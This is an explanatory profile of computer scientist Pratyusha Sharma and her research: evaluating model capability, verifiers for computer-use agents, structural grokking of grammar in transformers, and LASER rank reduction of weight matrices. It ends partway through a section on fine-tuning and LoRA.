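# Pratyusha Sharma: career and research on how language models work

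## Who is Pratyusha Sharma, and what does she set out to understand?

Pratyusha Sharma is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies what neural networks learn internally, especially those that process language. She has also used computational methods to analyze sperm whale calls and to help robots plan. She wrote nearly all her papers with collaborators, including several with Antonio Torralba and Jacob Andreas, who supervised her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

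### Career

Sharma is Assistant Professor of Computer Science and Data Science at NYU's Courant Institute and Center for Data Science. NYU Computer Science's *All Faculty* list gives her starting date as September 2026, and NYU Courant introduced her on August 31 in *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members (AY 2026-27)* (2026). Her NYU Center for Data Science profile still describes her as "incoming", probably because it was written before the term began. It is less clear whether she has kept her job at Microsoft Research, where she became a Senior Researcher in 2025. NYU Courant dates that job "since 2025" and gives no end date. Microsoft lists her as a Senior Researcher and mentions the NYU appointment, but does not say whether she would hold both.

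Sharma was an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, and then spent a year as a research intern under Abhinav Gupta at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute before going to MIT. During her PhD, she spent summers at Microsoft Research in New York and at NVIDIA's robotics lab in Seattle, according to her homepage.

In the National Geographic article *What are animals saying?*, Peele (2024) reports that Sharma had considered a robotics PhD before she joined Project CETI, an effort to decode sperm whale communication, in her second semester at MIT. At that point she had never studied animals or seen a whale.

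Her thesis, *Discovering and Engineering the Computation Underlying Large Intelligent Agents*, dates from May 2025. The *Thesis Defense* notice from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) lists Torralba, Andreas, the roboticist Daniela Rus and the language researcher Yejin Choi as her committee.

In 2024, when she was about to look for a faculty job, Sharma was selected for Rising Stars in EECS, a program for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. On September 25 of that year, she was one of nine researchers who presented their work at the first workshop in UMass Amherst's *Rising Stars in Generative AI* program. Her NYU biography also lists a Rising Star award in data science, without a year. She gave a TED AI talk titled *How AI is decoding the language of sperm whales* no later than the summer of 2025, since the biography for a lecture she gave that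 year mentions it.

### Language models and what they learn

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, or missing pieces, from the surrounding text. Most language models are transformers, which represent each piece of text as a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. At the word "it", for instance, the attention part computes a weight for each position available to it, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

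MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

where x is the vector at one position, f is a fixed function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that turns one vector into another. The attention part has weight matrices of its own.

The numbers in these tables start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the network on a stretch of text, measures how much probability the network gave to the piece that came next, and changes every number slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No one writes grammar rules or facts into the tables by hand, so no one can simply look up which ones ended up there.

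This matters because different internal solutions can produce the same answers on familiar material. A network that has seen many sums may have memorized them, or it may have learned to carry digits. It would do well on those sums either way, so we could only tell which it had learned by testing it on new ones. Generalization is correct performance on inputs that differ from those seen in training, and in much of her work Sharma studies how it depends on the solution inside the network.

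### What she wants to find out

Sharma says she wants to "understand systems that exhibit broadly intelligent behaviors", meaning both AI systems and living organisms, and to build better AI systems. She is interested in language for its "structure more than form". This structure is compositional, meaning that small parts combine by rules into larger ones, as words do in phrases and phrases in sentences. Engineers mostly don't build this structure into general-purpose models, yet the models handle language well. In her 2024 abstract for Rising Stars in EECS, she asks whether researchers can build tools to discover how models represent structure implicitly, and whether they could use that knowledge to improve the models or learn about the world the models describe.

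The thesis pursues this along three lines. The first examines the solutions that language models learn and uses the findings to improve the models without further training, by up to 30 percentage points on some language understanding benchmarks. The second treats sperm whale communication as another black box, a language-like system whose structure has to be inferred from recordings. The third gives robots and other embodied agents an internal "language of thought", built from parts in a hierarchy, to help them plan over many steps. The abstract links the three with the observation that simple structures underlie complex behavior in both organisms and AI systems. This claim is broad for three rather different bodies of work to support, so it is best read as a statement of what she looks for.

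She intends to extend her animal research beyond whales. In the abstract of her 2025 lecture at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Towards Understanding the Communication of Animals*, she proposes a general, data-driven framework for decoding the communication of many species. Her views on AI safety, risk or governance do not appear on her homepage, in her thesis abstract or in her profiles at NYU and Microsoft.

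### What a claim about a model's ability means

Two of her papers address how to tell what a model can do, a question that comes before explaining how it works. In the earlier paper, *Pseudointelligence*, which is theoretical, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue that a claim of intelligence has meaning only relative to a stated evaluator. The three, then at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, contributed equally.

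They take the idea from pseudorandomness, a concept in cryptography and complexity theory, and illustrate it with a coin that Tessa tosses and Obi calls. The toss is random enough to be fair if Obi has only his eyesight to go on, but the same toss is not if he has sensors that measure the coin's initial conditions and a computer that can work out the result in a millisecond. A source of numbers is therefore pseudorandom *against* a particular class of observers if none of them can tell it apart from true randomness by more than some small margin ε.

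Murty and colleagues carry this over to models. They define a capability μ as a distribution over queries and acceptable responses, in effect an ideal respondent. An evaluator e puts a series of queries to a respondent, and may choose each query in the light of the earlier answers. At the end it accepts the respondent as the real thing or rejects it. How well the evaluator separates a model g from the ideal is the difference between two probabilities:

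dist(g, μ) = | Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ] |

Suppose an evaluator accepts the ideal respondent 98% of the time and the model 90% of the time. The difference is 0.08, so the model passes if ε is 0.1 and fails if ε is 0.05.

The full definition applies to the procedure that produces models, because Sharma and her coauthors regard intelligence as the ability to learn capabilities rather than the possession of any one of them. One learner receives samples of a capability and outputs a model. A second learner receives different samples of the same capability and outputs an evaluator aimed at it. The first learner is pseudointelligent, with respect to those evaluators and a given set of capabilities, if for every capability in the set the distinction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for any ε and δ, though both learners may receive more samples as ε and δ get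 smaller.

A careless evaluator makes the label "pseudointelligent" worthless. An evaluator that accepts everything has a distinction of zero for every model, so every model is pseudointelligent against it. Sharma and her coauthors therefore ask anyone who claims a capability for a model to name the evaluator too. They also argue that when developers put more resources into models, someone should put more into evaluation, including more samples, more computing power and a richer class of possible evaluators. A fixed test set is a weak evaluator in this scheme because it amounts to a memorized list of questions with one accepted answer each, and a model can pass by learning shortcuts that happen to give the right answers.

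Researchers sometimes evaluate a trained model with a judge derived directly from that model. Under the definition, this self-evaluation cannot support a claim of intelligence, because the model and the evaluator must come from independent samples. The paper allows that self-evaluation may still be useful for other purposes, such as helping human evaluators.

The paper offers a vocabulary but proves no theorems with it. It leaves to future work any bound relating the number of samples an evaluator needs to the number the model had, and without such a bound the framework can't be used to calculate how much more evaluation is needed. The framework also requires samples of the ideal capability, which are easy to produce for addition but much harder for legal advice, where experts disagree about which answers are acceptable. The paper also states that pseudointelligence does not cover whether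 a model responds ethically, and that nobody should use it as a "rubber stamp" in place of a case-by-case assessment before deployment.

### Checking whether an agent did its job

A computer use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. When it is asked to book a table, it produces a long record of actions and screenshots, and a person or a program has to decide whether it succeeded. Developers use these judgments to calculate benchmark scores and to choose which runs to reward in training, so the agent learns the wrong things if the judgments are faulty.

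*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, an automatic judge for web tasks. Corby Rosset of Microsoft Research led the work, and Sharma is the second of five authors. A language model first writes a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores the rubric in one go tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. The verifier then rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. Older verifiers load a large batch of screenshots at once or look only at the last few, so they can easily miss a decisive moment in the middle of a long run.

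The output includes a process score and a separate outcome judgment. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only criteria that turned out to apply. The outcome is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An agent that buys the product along with a warranty nobody asked for also fails on outcome, and loses some process points.

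The team tested the verifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labeled another 106. The table gives results for the outcome judgment, with the in-house set first in each cell. False positives are given as the share of human-judged failures that the verifier passed. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

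| Verifier | Underlying model | False positives | Successes missed | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

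The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects about a third of the successful ones. That may be a good tradeoff for training, since discarding a success does less harm than rewarding a failure. But it makes agents score too low when the verifier is used to measure how good they are.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the verifier's design rather than the newer model inside it. The table only partly supports this. Giving WebVoyager the newer model cuts its false positives on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, most of the way to 1%. But the older verifiers still don't agree well with people overall, because they miss more successes after the upgrade. The 8% is also a better guide than the 1%, because the team developed the verifier by testing successive versions on the in-house runs.

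The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other also needs care. The annotators' κ with one another was 0.53 to 0.57, close to the verifier's 0.58. But in a separate analysis of the Browserbase labels, agreement with the verifier was 0.39 when annotators judged without seeing its output, and rose to 0.63 once they had read its reasoning. Nearly all those who changed their minds went from success to failure. The paper's explanation is that the verifier had pointed out failures the annotators missed. That is plausible for records this long, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

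The choice of evaluator can greatly change a benchmark result. On the WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own verifier gives Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gives it an outcome success rate of 37.9%. This is an example of the general problem *Pseudointelligence* describes, that a score means little unless one knows which evaluator produced it.

The team also tried to automate the design work. Rosset had needed 32 experiments over three weeks to bring κ to about 0.7. An AI research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, given the design principles but none of the prompts, leveled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. It made cautious, incremental edits and missed the structural changes behind the largest gains. When the agent started from Rosset's best version, it improved on it.

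## Do language models learn structure that nobody taught them?

To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front to get "Can the dog that is barking swim?" Moving "is", the first auxiliary verb, would give "Is the dog that barking can swim?", which isn't English. The right choice depends on how the words group together. "The dog that is barking" is the subject, a single unit, and "can" goes with the main verb "swim" outside it. Sentences are hierarchical in this sense, and one can draw the grouping as a tree.

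Children form such questions correctly by about age five, even though they rarely hear sentences showing that "move the first auxiliary" is wrong. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than one in a thousand of the sentences adults say to them do so. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that people are born with a bias toward hierarchical rules. Transformers have no built-in grammar, so researchers can use them to test whether a learner needs one.

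### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Most of these tests use small models trained from scratch on a dataset by Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen. It has 100,000 training examples. In half of them the model must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it simply copies a statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, give this example of a question pair:

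- My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
- Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

Here "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main one, so "move the first" and "move the main" give the same answer, as they do for every question pair in the training data. The two rules give different answers for a sentence such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". "Move the first" produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", and "move the main" produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" A model that learned either rule would score 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, but on sentences like this one it would score 0% with the first rule and 100% with the second, hierarchical rule.

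### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

Sharma worked on this problem with Shikhar Murty and Christopher Manning at Stanford and Jacob Andreas at MIT. Murty was first author of the three papers they wrote together. The earliest, *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022), looked for hierarchy in the network's computation rather than in its answers.

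A tree-structured network works from the bottom up. It combines "red" and "apples" into a vector for "red apples", then combines that vector with the rest of the sentence, so the vector for "red apples" is the same in any sentence. A transformer has no such restriction, because attention can mix in information from anywhere in the sentence. The method measures how closely a trained transformer behaves as if it had this restriction.

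It computes a vector for each phrase p twice, once in the full sentence S and once with attention to the words outside the phrase blocked. The distance between the two is

SCI(S, p) = d(v_p, ṽ_p)

where v_p is the vector in context and ṽ_p the vector without it. (SCI stands for "span contextual invariance", although a *low* value means that context matters little.) A parsing algorithm then looks for the way of bracketing the sentence whose phrases have the lowest total distance. This bracketing is the tree projection. The tree-likeness score is the average total for random trees minus the total for the chosen tree. If random trees average 0.9 and the chosen one totals 0.3, the score is 0.6. Without the subtraction, a network that ignored context entirely would look perfectly tree-like, since every tree would have a low total.

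Murty and his coauthors proved that the best tree-structured approximation to the transformer has an error no greater than the lowest possible total. They then tracked eight encoders (the part of a transformer that reads the input) on three tasks, such as converting questions about US geography into logical formulas. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training, and on two of the tasks the trees moved toward the correct grammatical analysis. On the two tasks where they made the comparison, tree-likeness was a better predictor of accuracy on new combinations of words than accuracy on familiar examples was.

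There are two reasons for caution. First, the method can find trees without knowing the correct ones, but the team used correct trees to choose the layer at which the blocking starts, which probably inflates the measured match with grammar. Second, the result did not hold for five encoders trained to fill in missing words in the same small datasets. At most three of them became more tree-like, and none of their trees moved toward the correct analysis.

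### Structural grokking

In grokking, a network starts to do well on new problems long after it has mastered its training examples. Other researchers had described this in small arithmetic-like tasks. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found something similar with grammar and called it structural grokking. Earlier studies had reported accuracies below 20% on unfamiliar sentences and concluded that ordinary transformers fail to generalize hierarchically, but they had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving.

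The team used three datasets. The first was the question task. In the second, the model had to change a past-tense sentence to the present, so that "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "My zebra by the yaks swims". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "swim". The third consisted of strings of brackets, with 20 types nested up to 10 deep, and the model had to choose the right closing bracket in patterns absent from training. For each dataset, the team trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using 10 random seeds per depth to set details such as the starting weights. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or 400,000 for the brackets.

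On all three, accuracy on unfamiliar examples kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had leveled off. The paper's text gives only upper bounds for the averages at the best depth. For questions, the average was below 40% at the point where earlier studies would have stopped and below 90% at the end. For verb tense, the bounds were 50% and 80%. The introduction gives the final average as 80%, with several runs close to perfect.

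Depth also mattered on the question and tense tasks. Most runs at middle depths eventually passed 80%, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. The earlier studies used models with one to three layers or with twelve, which may be another reason for their failures.

The team then tested which internal properties predicted the best depth. Earlier research had proposed the size of the weights (their norm) and attention sparsity, the degree to which attention concentrates on a few positions. Both grew in every model, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. Tree-likeness was highest at the best depth on both tasks. This suggests a link, but the comparison covered only three depths per task and doesn't show that tree-likeness causes the generalization. Even the models that failed to generalize had tree projections close to the correct grammar.

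Murty and his coauthors acknowledge that their models were small and that all their language data was English generated by artificial grammars. They also didn't vary the amount of training data.

### Why some models switch rules and others don't

In later work, Ahuja and colleagues reproduced the delayed improvement, but its causes seem more complicated than training time and depth. Average accuracies were about 75% on questions and verb tense, and some runs reached 100%. Of the five training objectives Ahuja and colleagues compared, only ordinary language modeling, where the model has to predict every word of both the statement and the question, led to strong results on all their tasks. Earlier studies had trained models to predict only the output sentence, which they think probably explains why those models failed.

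They also found both rules inside the same network. An attention part consists of several units called heads, and the team searched for sets of heads that would implement one rule with the other heads switched off. In a model that got 30% of unfamiliar questions right, one set scored 100% and another 0%, with no change to the weights. The team could find both kinds of set for most of training. The search for the first set used 100 of the unfamiliar examples, but the same search failed on untrained networks. This evidence suggests that structural grokking is more like a gradual shift between two rules the network already contains than the sudden discovery of a rule.

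Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trace that competition to the training data. The key feature is center embedding, where a clause sits between a subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Such sentences can't appear among the training questions, because they would reveal the rule, but the original dataset includes them among the statements to copy. None of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when Qin and her coauthors removed these statements, but most runs did when all the statements to copy were center-embedded.

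Nobody taught the models the structure directly, since no training question showed which rule was right. But the copying examples made hierarchy useful for predicting words. A model can't easily predict a verb's form without keeping track of its subject, which may be a whole clause away.

Qin and her coauthors also found that accuracy on familiar sentences was stable in every run, but in many runs accuracy on unfamiliar sentences swung up and down throughout training. On the question task, the runs that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0% when the data was varied enough. With fewer than five distinct sentence structures among the statements to copy, models memorized those structures. Between five and twenty, training was unstable, and with fifty or more it reliably produced the hierarchical rule. An average of 80% can therefore combine runs with very different outcomes. The earlier paper's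 count of runs that "eventually" crossed 80% could also include some that later fell back below it.

### Whole sentences, natural text and other languages

Researchers have usually scored only the first word of the answer in the question test. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also measured the probability that a model would get the whole question right, and note that this was typically 0% in earlier work. Their ordinary transformer tended to choose the right first word, but its complete questions more often followed the "move the first" rule. A high first-word score is therefore weaker evidence of hierarchical grammar than it seems. But their models were far smaller than those in the grokking studies, with about 200,000 parameters compared with 18 million for Ahuja and colleagues' question model.

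DuSell and Cotterell got better results by adding a stack, a form of memory that retrieves the most recently stored item first, which suits nested phrases. Their best model produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time, without unusually long training. Sharma had worked on a related idea two years earlier in *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which gave attention a running record of how deeply each word is nested. This method matched an ordinary transformer's grammatical generalization with a third to a fifth of the data. It needs text labeled with grammatical trees, whereas DuSell and Cotterell's model learns from plain sentences.

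The artificial grammars are a larger limitation, and Yang and colleagues addressed it by training models on 10 to 100 million words of mostly natural text. The smaller sets approximate what a child hears by age five, and about three quarters of their text is transcribed speech. In one of the tests, a model had to give a higher probability to "Will the man who did read the book leave?" than to an ungrammatical version. Transformers did better than chance after training on 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children as the amount of text grew. Children and models took different tests, so only the trends are comparable. Still, these results are better evidence than the walrus sentences that a model can learn some hierarchy from ordinary language.

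It is less clear that what the models learn is an abstract principle. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained models on one language with evidence for hierarchical verb agreement, and then on English text from which they had removed such evidence. If the models had learned a general preference for hierarchy, it should have carried over. On their main test, where chance is 50%, the evidence in the first language raised accuracy in English by these amounts:

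| First language | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 |

The gains from other languages are tiny, and on a second, smaller test the German evidence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The transfer also failed when the team used English in both stages but gave every word a new code in the second. The models' knowledge of hierarchy seems to have been tied largely to particular words.

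### What text-trained models know about images

Text contains evidence of how sentences are structured, but it is less obvious that it could teach a model what things look like. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write code that draws shapes, objects and whole scenes. Sharma and Rott Shaham contributed equally to the paper. The models could draw fairly complex scenes, such as a chef beside a counter with jars, but did poorly on textures and precise shapes. They were much worse at recognizing people's drawings when given them as code. With five options to choose from, GPT-4 was right 23% of the time for objects and 21% for scenes, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5 reached 38% for scenes. Repeatedly asking GPT-3.5 to improve its own drawings brought their quality close to GPT-4's,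 and worked better than picking the best of 20 separate attempts.

The team also trained a vision network on 1.3 million images made by blending the models' drawings, and tested how well its features could classify real photographs. With a simple classifier on top, the network got 36% right on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. An untrained network got 4%, and one trained on real photographs got 56%. So the drawings carry useful visual information. Training on other computer-generated images worked better, giving 45%, and adding the drawings to them raised this only to 46%. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines what training on images adds to what a model learns from language alone.

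### Training a model to summarize the past

If useful structure doesn't reliably emerge by itself, researchers can change what the model has to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Jayden Teoh led the work at Microsoft Research, and Sharma is one of ten authors. A transformer can look back at all the earlier text, so it has little need to compress that text into a summary. The method, NextLat, adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal vector from its current one and the next piece of text. Training penalizes this network's errors alongside the usual errors in predicting text. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions were perfect, each vector would contain all the information from the earlier text that is relevant to predicting what follows.

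One test used random routes through Manhattan, where a good internal model should resemble the street map. Models trained the ordinary way and with NextLat both produced legal next turns 100% of the time. But when the researchers forced frequent detours, the ordinary model completed valid routes 85% of the time and the NextLat model 95%. Two rival methods that predict several pieces of text ahead reached 95% and 87%. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 59%. The benefit for general language was much smaller. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, and prediction of ordinary text became slightly worse. The clearest practical gain was that generation became up to 3.3 times faster, because the small network can draft several pieces of text for the transformer to check at once.

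## What happens when a trained model's weight matrices are simplified or changed?

Sharma has studied models by editing their weight matrices after training, and by comparing the matrices before and after further training. Both approaches depend on splitting a matrix into simple pieces.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

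Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a number σ, and outputs a vector of that size along another direction, u. The σ values are the singular values, and the u and v directions are the singular vectors. The v directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the length of any vector along (1, 1) and leaves vectors along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

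| | Singular value | First row | Second row | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3 and 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| First piece | 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Second piece | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces whose singular value isn't zero. Rank reduction keeps only the pieces with the largest singular values. Here it would keep the first piece, and the output for (1, 0) would change from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). No other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. One would therefore expect a model with a reduced matrix to be, at best, slightly worse than the original.

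### LASER

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reports that reducing the rank of a model's weight matrices sometimes makes the model much better. Sharma led the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, with Jordan Ash and Dipendra Misra advising. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), requires choosing the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the full rank to keep. For each model and task, they tried many settings on 20% of the data, chose the most accurate, and tested it on the other 80%. They mostly searched the MLP matrices, because reducing attention matrices did little harm or good.

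The results are from 2023, and the models are now old. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, came out in 2021, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 came out in 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
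| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Profession from a short biography | 75.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 54.9 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning (who knows what) | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 62.0 |

The average gain was about 8 points for GPT-J, 6 for Llama 2 and 3 for RoBERTa, a model from 2019. The best edits were often drastic. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the best one kept 1% of the rank of an MLP matrix in the last layer, or about 40 pieces out of 4,096. Reducing several matrices raised accuracy on that test to 29.2%.

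LASER's edits help with specific tasks rather than improving the model overall. The best layer to reduce differed from task to task, and reducing early layers usually did harm. The search for the best edit needs labeled examples, about 13,000 for CounterFact, although the paper describes LASER as needing no additional data. The edit also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it chooses between at each step, rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on which MLP matrix was reduced.

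In 6 of the 24 combinations of model and test, the loss got worse, meaning that the model gave the right answers less probability. GPT-J's loss on the gender test rose from 3.86 to 4.20 even though its accuracy rose to 97.5%. Accuracy on this test depends only on whether "male" or "female" is more probable, while the loss depends on the right word's probability among all possible words, so an edit can put the two words in the right order and still make both less likely.

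### Why removing pieces can help

GPT-J's training text is public, so Sharma and her coauthors could count how often it mentioned the subject of each CounterFact question together with the answer. Accuracy improved most on facts that rarely appeared in the text. The edit can't have added these facts, so the model must already have stored them in some form without using them in its answers.

The team then looked at questions that GPT-J got right only after the edit. The original model had often answered them with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the team did the opposite of LASER and kept only the pieces with small singular values, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a person's mother tongue. They hypothesize that the large and small pieces hold conflicting answers, which combine into a common word when the model uses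 the whole matrix.

They describe part of this evidence as anecdotal. In another of their experiments, setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without SVD, improved GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact by a similar amount, so the harmful material may not be specific to the pieces with small singular values.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give a simpler explanation for the generic words. They argue that MLPs tend to learn which words commonly follow which, such as "the" after "in", while attention learns to work out the answer from the rest of the text. Reducing an MLP matrix weakens these word associations, so the answer from attention has more effect on the output.

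They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. In each sequence, a trigger symbol was followed by the right answer half the time and by a fixed "noise" symbol the other half. The right answer varied between sequences. The trained model predicted noise about half the time, matching its training data. When the team removed the second layer's MLP, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the MLP gets a clear signal about the noise from few examples in the first step of training, while attention needs far more.

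This account doesn't depend on the small pieces containing rival answers, but Chen and colleagues did link noise to small singular values. They proved that in a toy model with no MLP and two possible answers, the noise ends up in the piece with the smaller singular value. The full model keeps predicting noise as often as it appeared in training, while the rank-one version eventually predicts the right answer almost every time.

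They also looked at Pythia-1B, a small language model, with the prompt "Madrid is located in". LASER cut the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%. But the original model's full continuation was "the north of Spain". That named the right country, although Madrid is in the middle of Spain, and the model would have predicted "Spain" immediately if the prompt had ended with "in the country of".

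Some of GPT-J's gain on CounterFact may come from getting to the answer sooner. Sharma and colleagues let it generate only one token, or piece of text, on that test, so an answer that began with "the" counted as wrong. Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens and gained only 2 points. Getting to the answer sooner can't explain all of GPT-J's improvement, because it could also generate ten tokens on WikidataQA and still gained 14 points.

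The benefit is also less certain when a prompt contains examples. Chen and colleagues tested LASER on three newer models using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It made all three more accurate when the prompt contained one or two worked examples, and less accurate when it contained four or eight. With one example, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%. Worked examples may provide some of the same benefit as the edit by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

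The evidence that MLPs supply generic words is stronger than the evidence for conflicting answers. But Chen and colleagues' account doesn't explain why the small pieces sometimes produced a wrong answer of the right type.

### A faster search

LASER's search takes a lot of computation. GPT-J has 28 layers with two MLP matrices each, so testing nine levels of reduction requires 504 edits. For CounterFact, that means running the model about 6.7 million times. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues tried to avoid most of this work in *Compress to Impress* (2025). Shiva Sreeram led the project at MIT, and Sharma is the third of four authors.

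Their method estimates which matrices are worth reducing before testing any edits. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, a table showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. A small change in one singular value σᵢ changes W by that amount times uᵢvᵢᵀ, so the effect on the loss is

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

In the two-by-two example, the second piece has u = v = (1, −1)/√2. If G had rows (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.2), the formula would give (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Lowering that singular value from 1 to 0.9 would reduce the loss by about 0.03.

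A positive number should therefore count in favor of shrinking a piece. The paper instead gives negative values as the reason to prune, and describes ranking matrices by the negative values among their last 20 pieces. This could be a wording error or a different sign convention, so anyone reimplementing the method should check this step first. The search has some protection against bad choices because it tests the candidate edits before choosing one.

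The team found that 100 examples were enough to pick the same top five matrices as 20% of the dataset, and they also used 100 examples to compare the candidate edits. They argue that the edit mainly adapts the model to the format of the questions, which a few examples are enough to show. The Madrid example fits this explanation. They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and reduced each block separately, since different rows may need different simplifications.

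The version that combines all these steps needed 52 times fewer model runs than LASER on average for GPT-J, and up to 93 times fewer on a single test. Its average accuracy was 0.95 points higher than LASER's, but this gain came entirely from Epistemic Reasoning, where it scored 62.2% against LASER's 38.3%. On the other seven tests, it was 2.3 points worse on average. Without the row blocks, the search needed 86.5 times fewer model runs than LASER on average, but its average accuracy was 0.51 points lower than LASER's.

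The paper's largest reported gain, 24.6 points over LASER, comes from the same test and may not reflect better reasoning. The test has two possible labels, and GPT-J scored 37.1% before any edit and 62.9% after the best one. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original model always gave one label and the edited model always gave the other. Sreeram and colleagues also reached 62.9% without splitting the matrix into blocks, so the splitting can't explain the gain.

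### Fine-tuning and intruder dimensions

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and learns only a low-rank change to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. The number α controls the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536.

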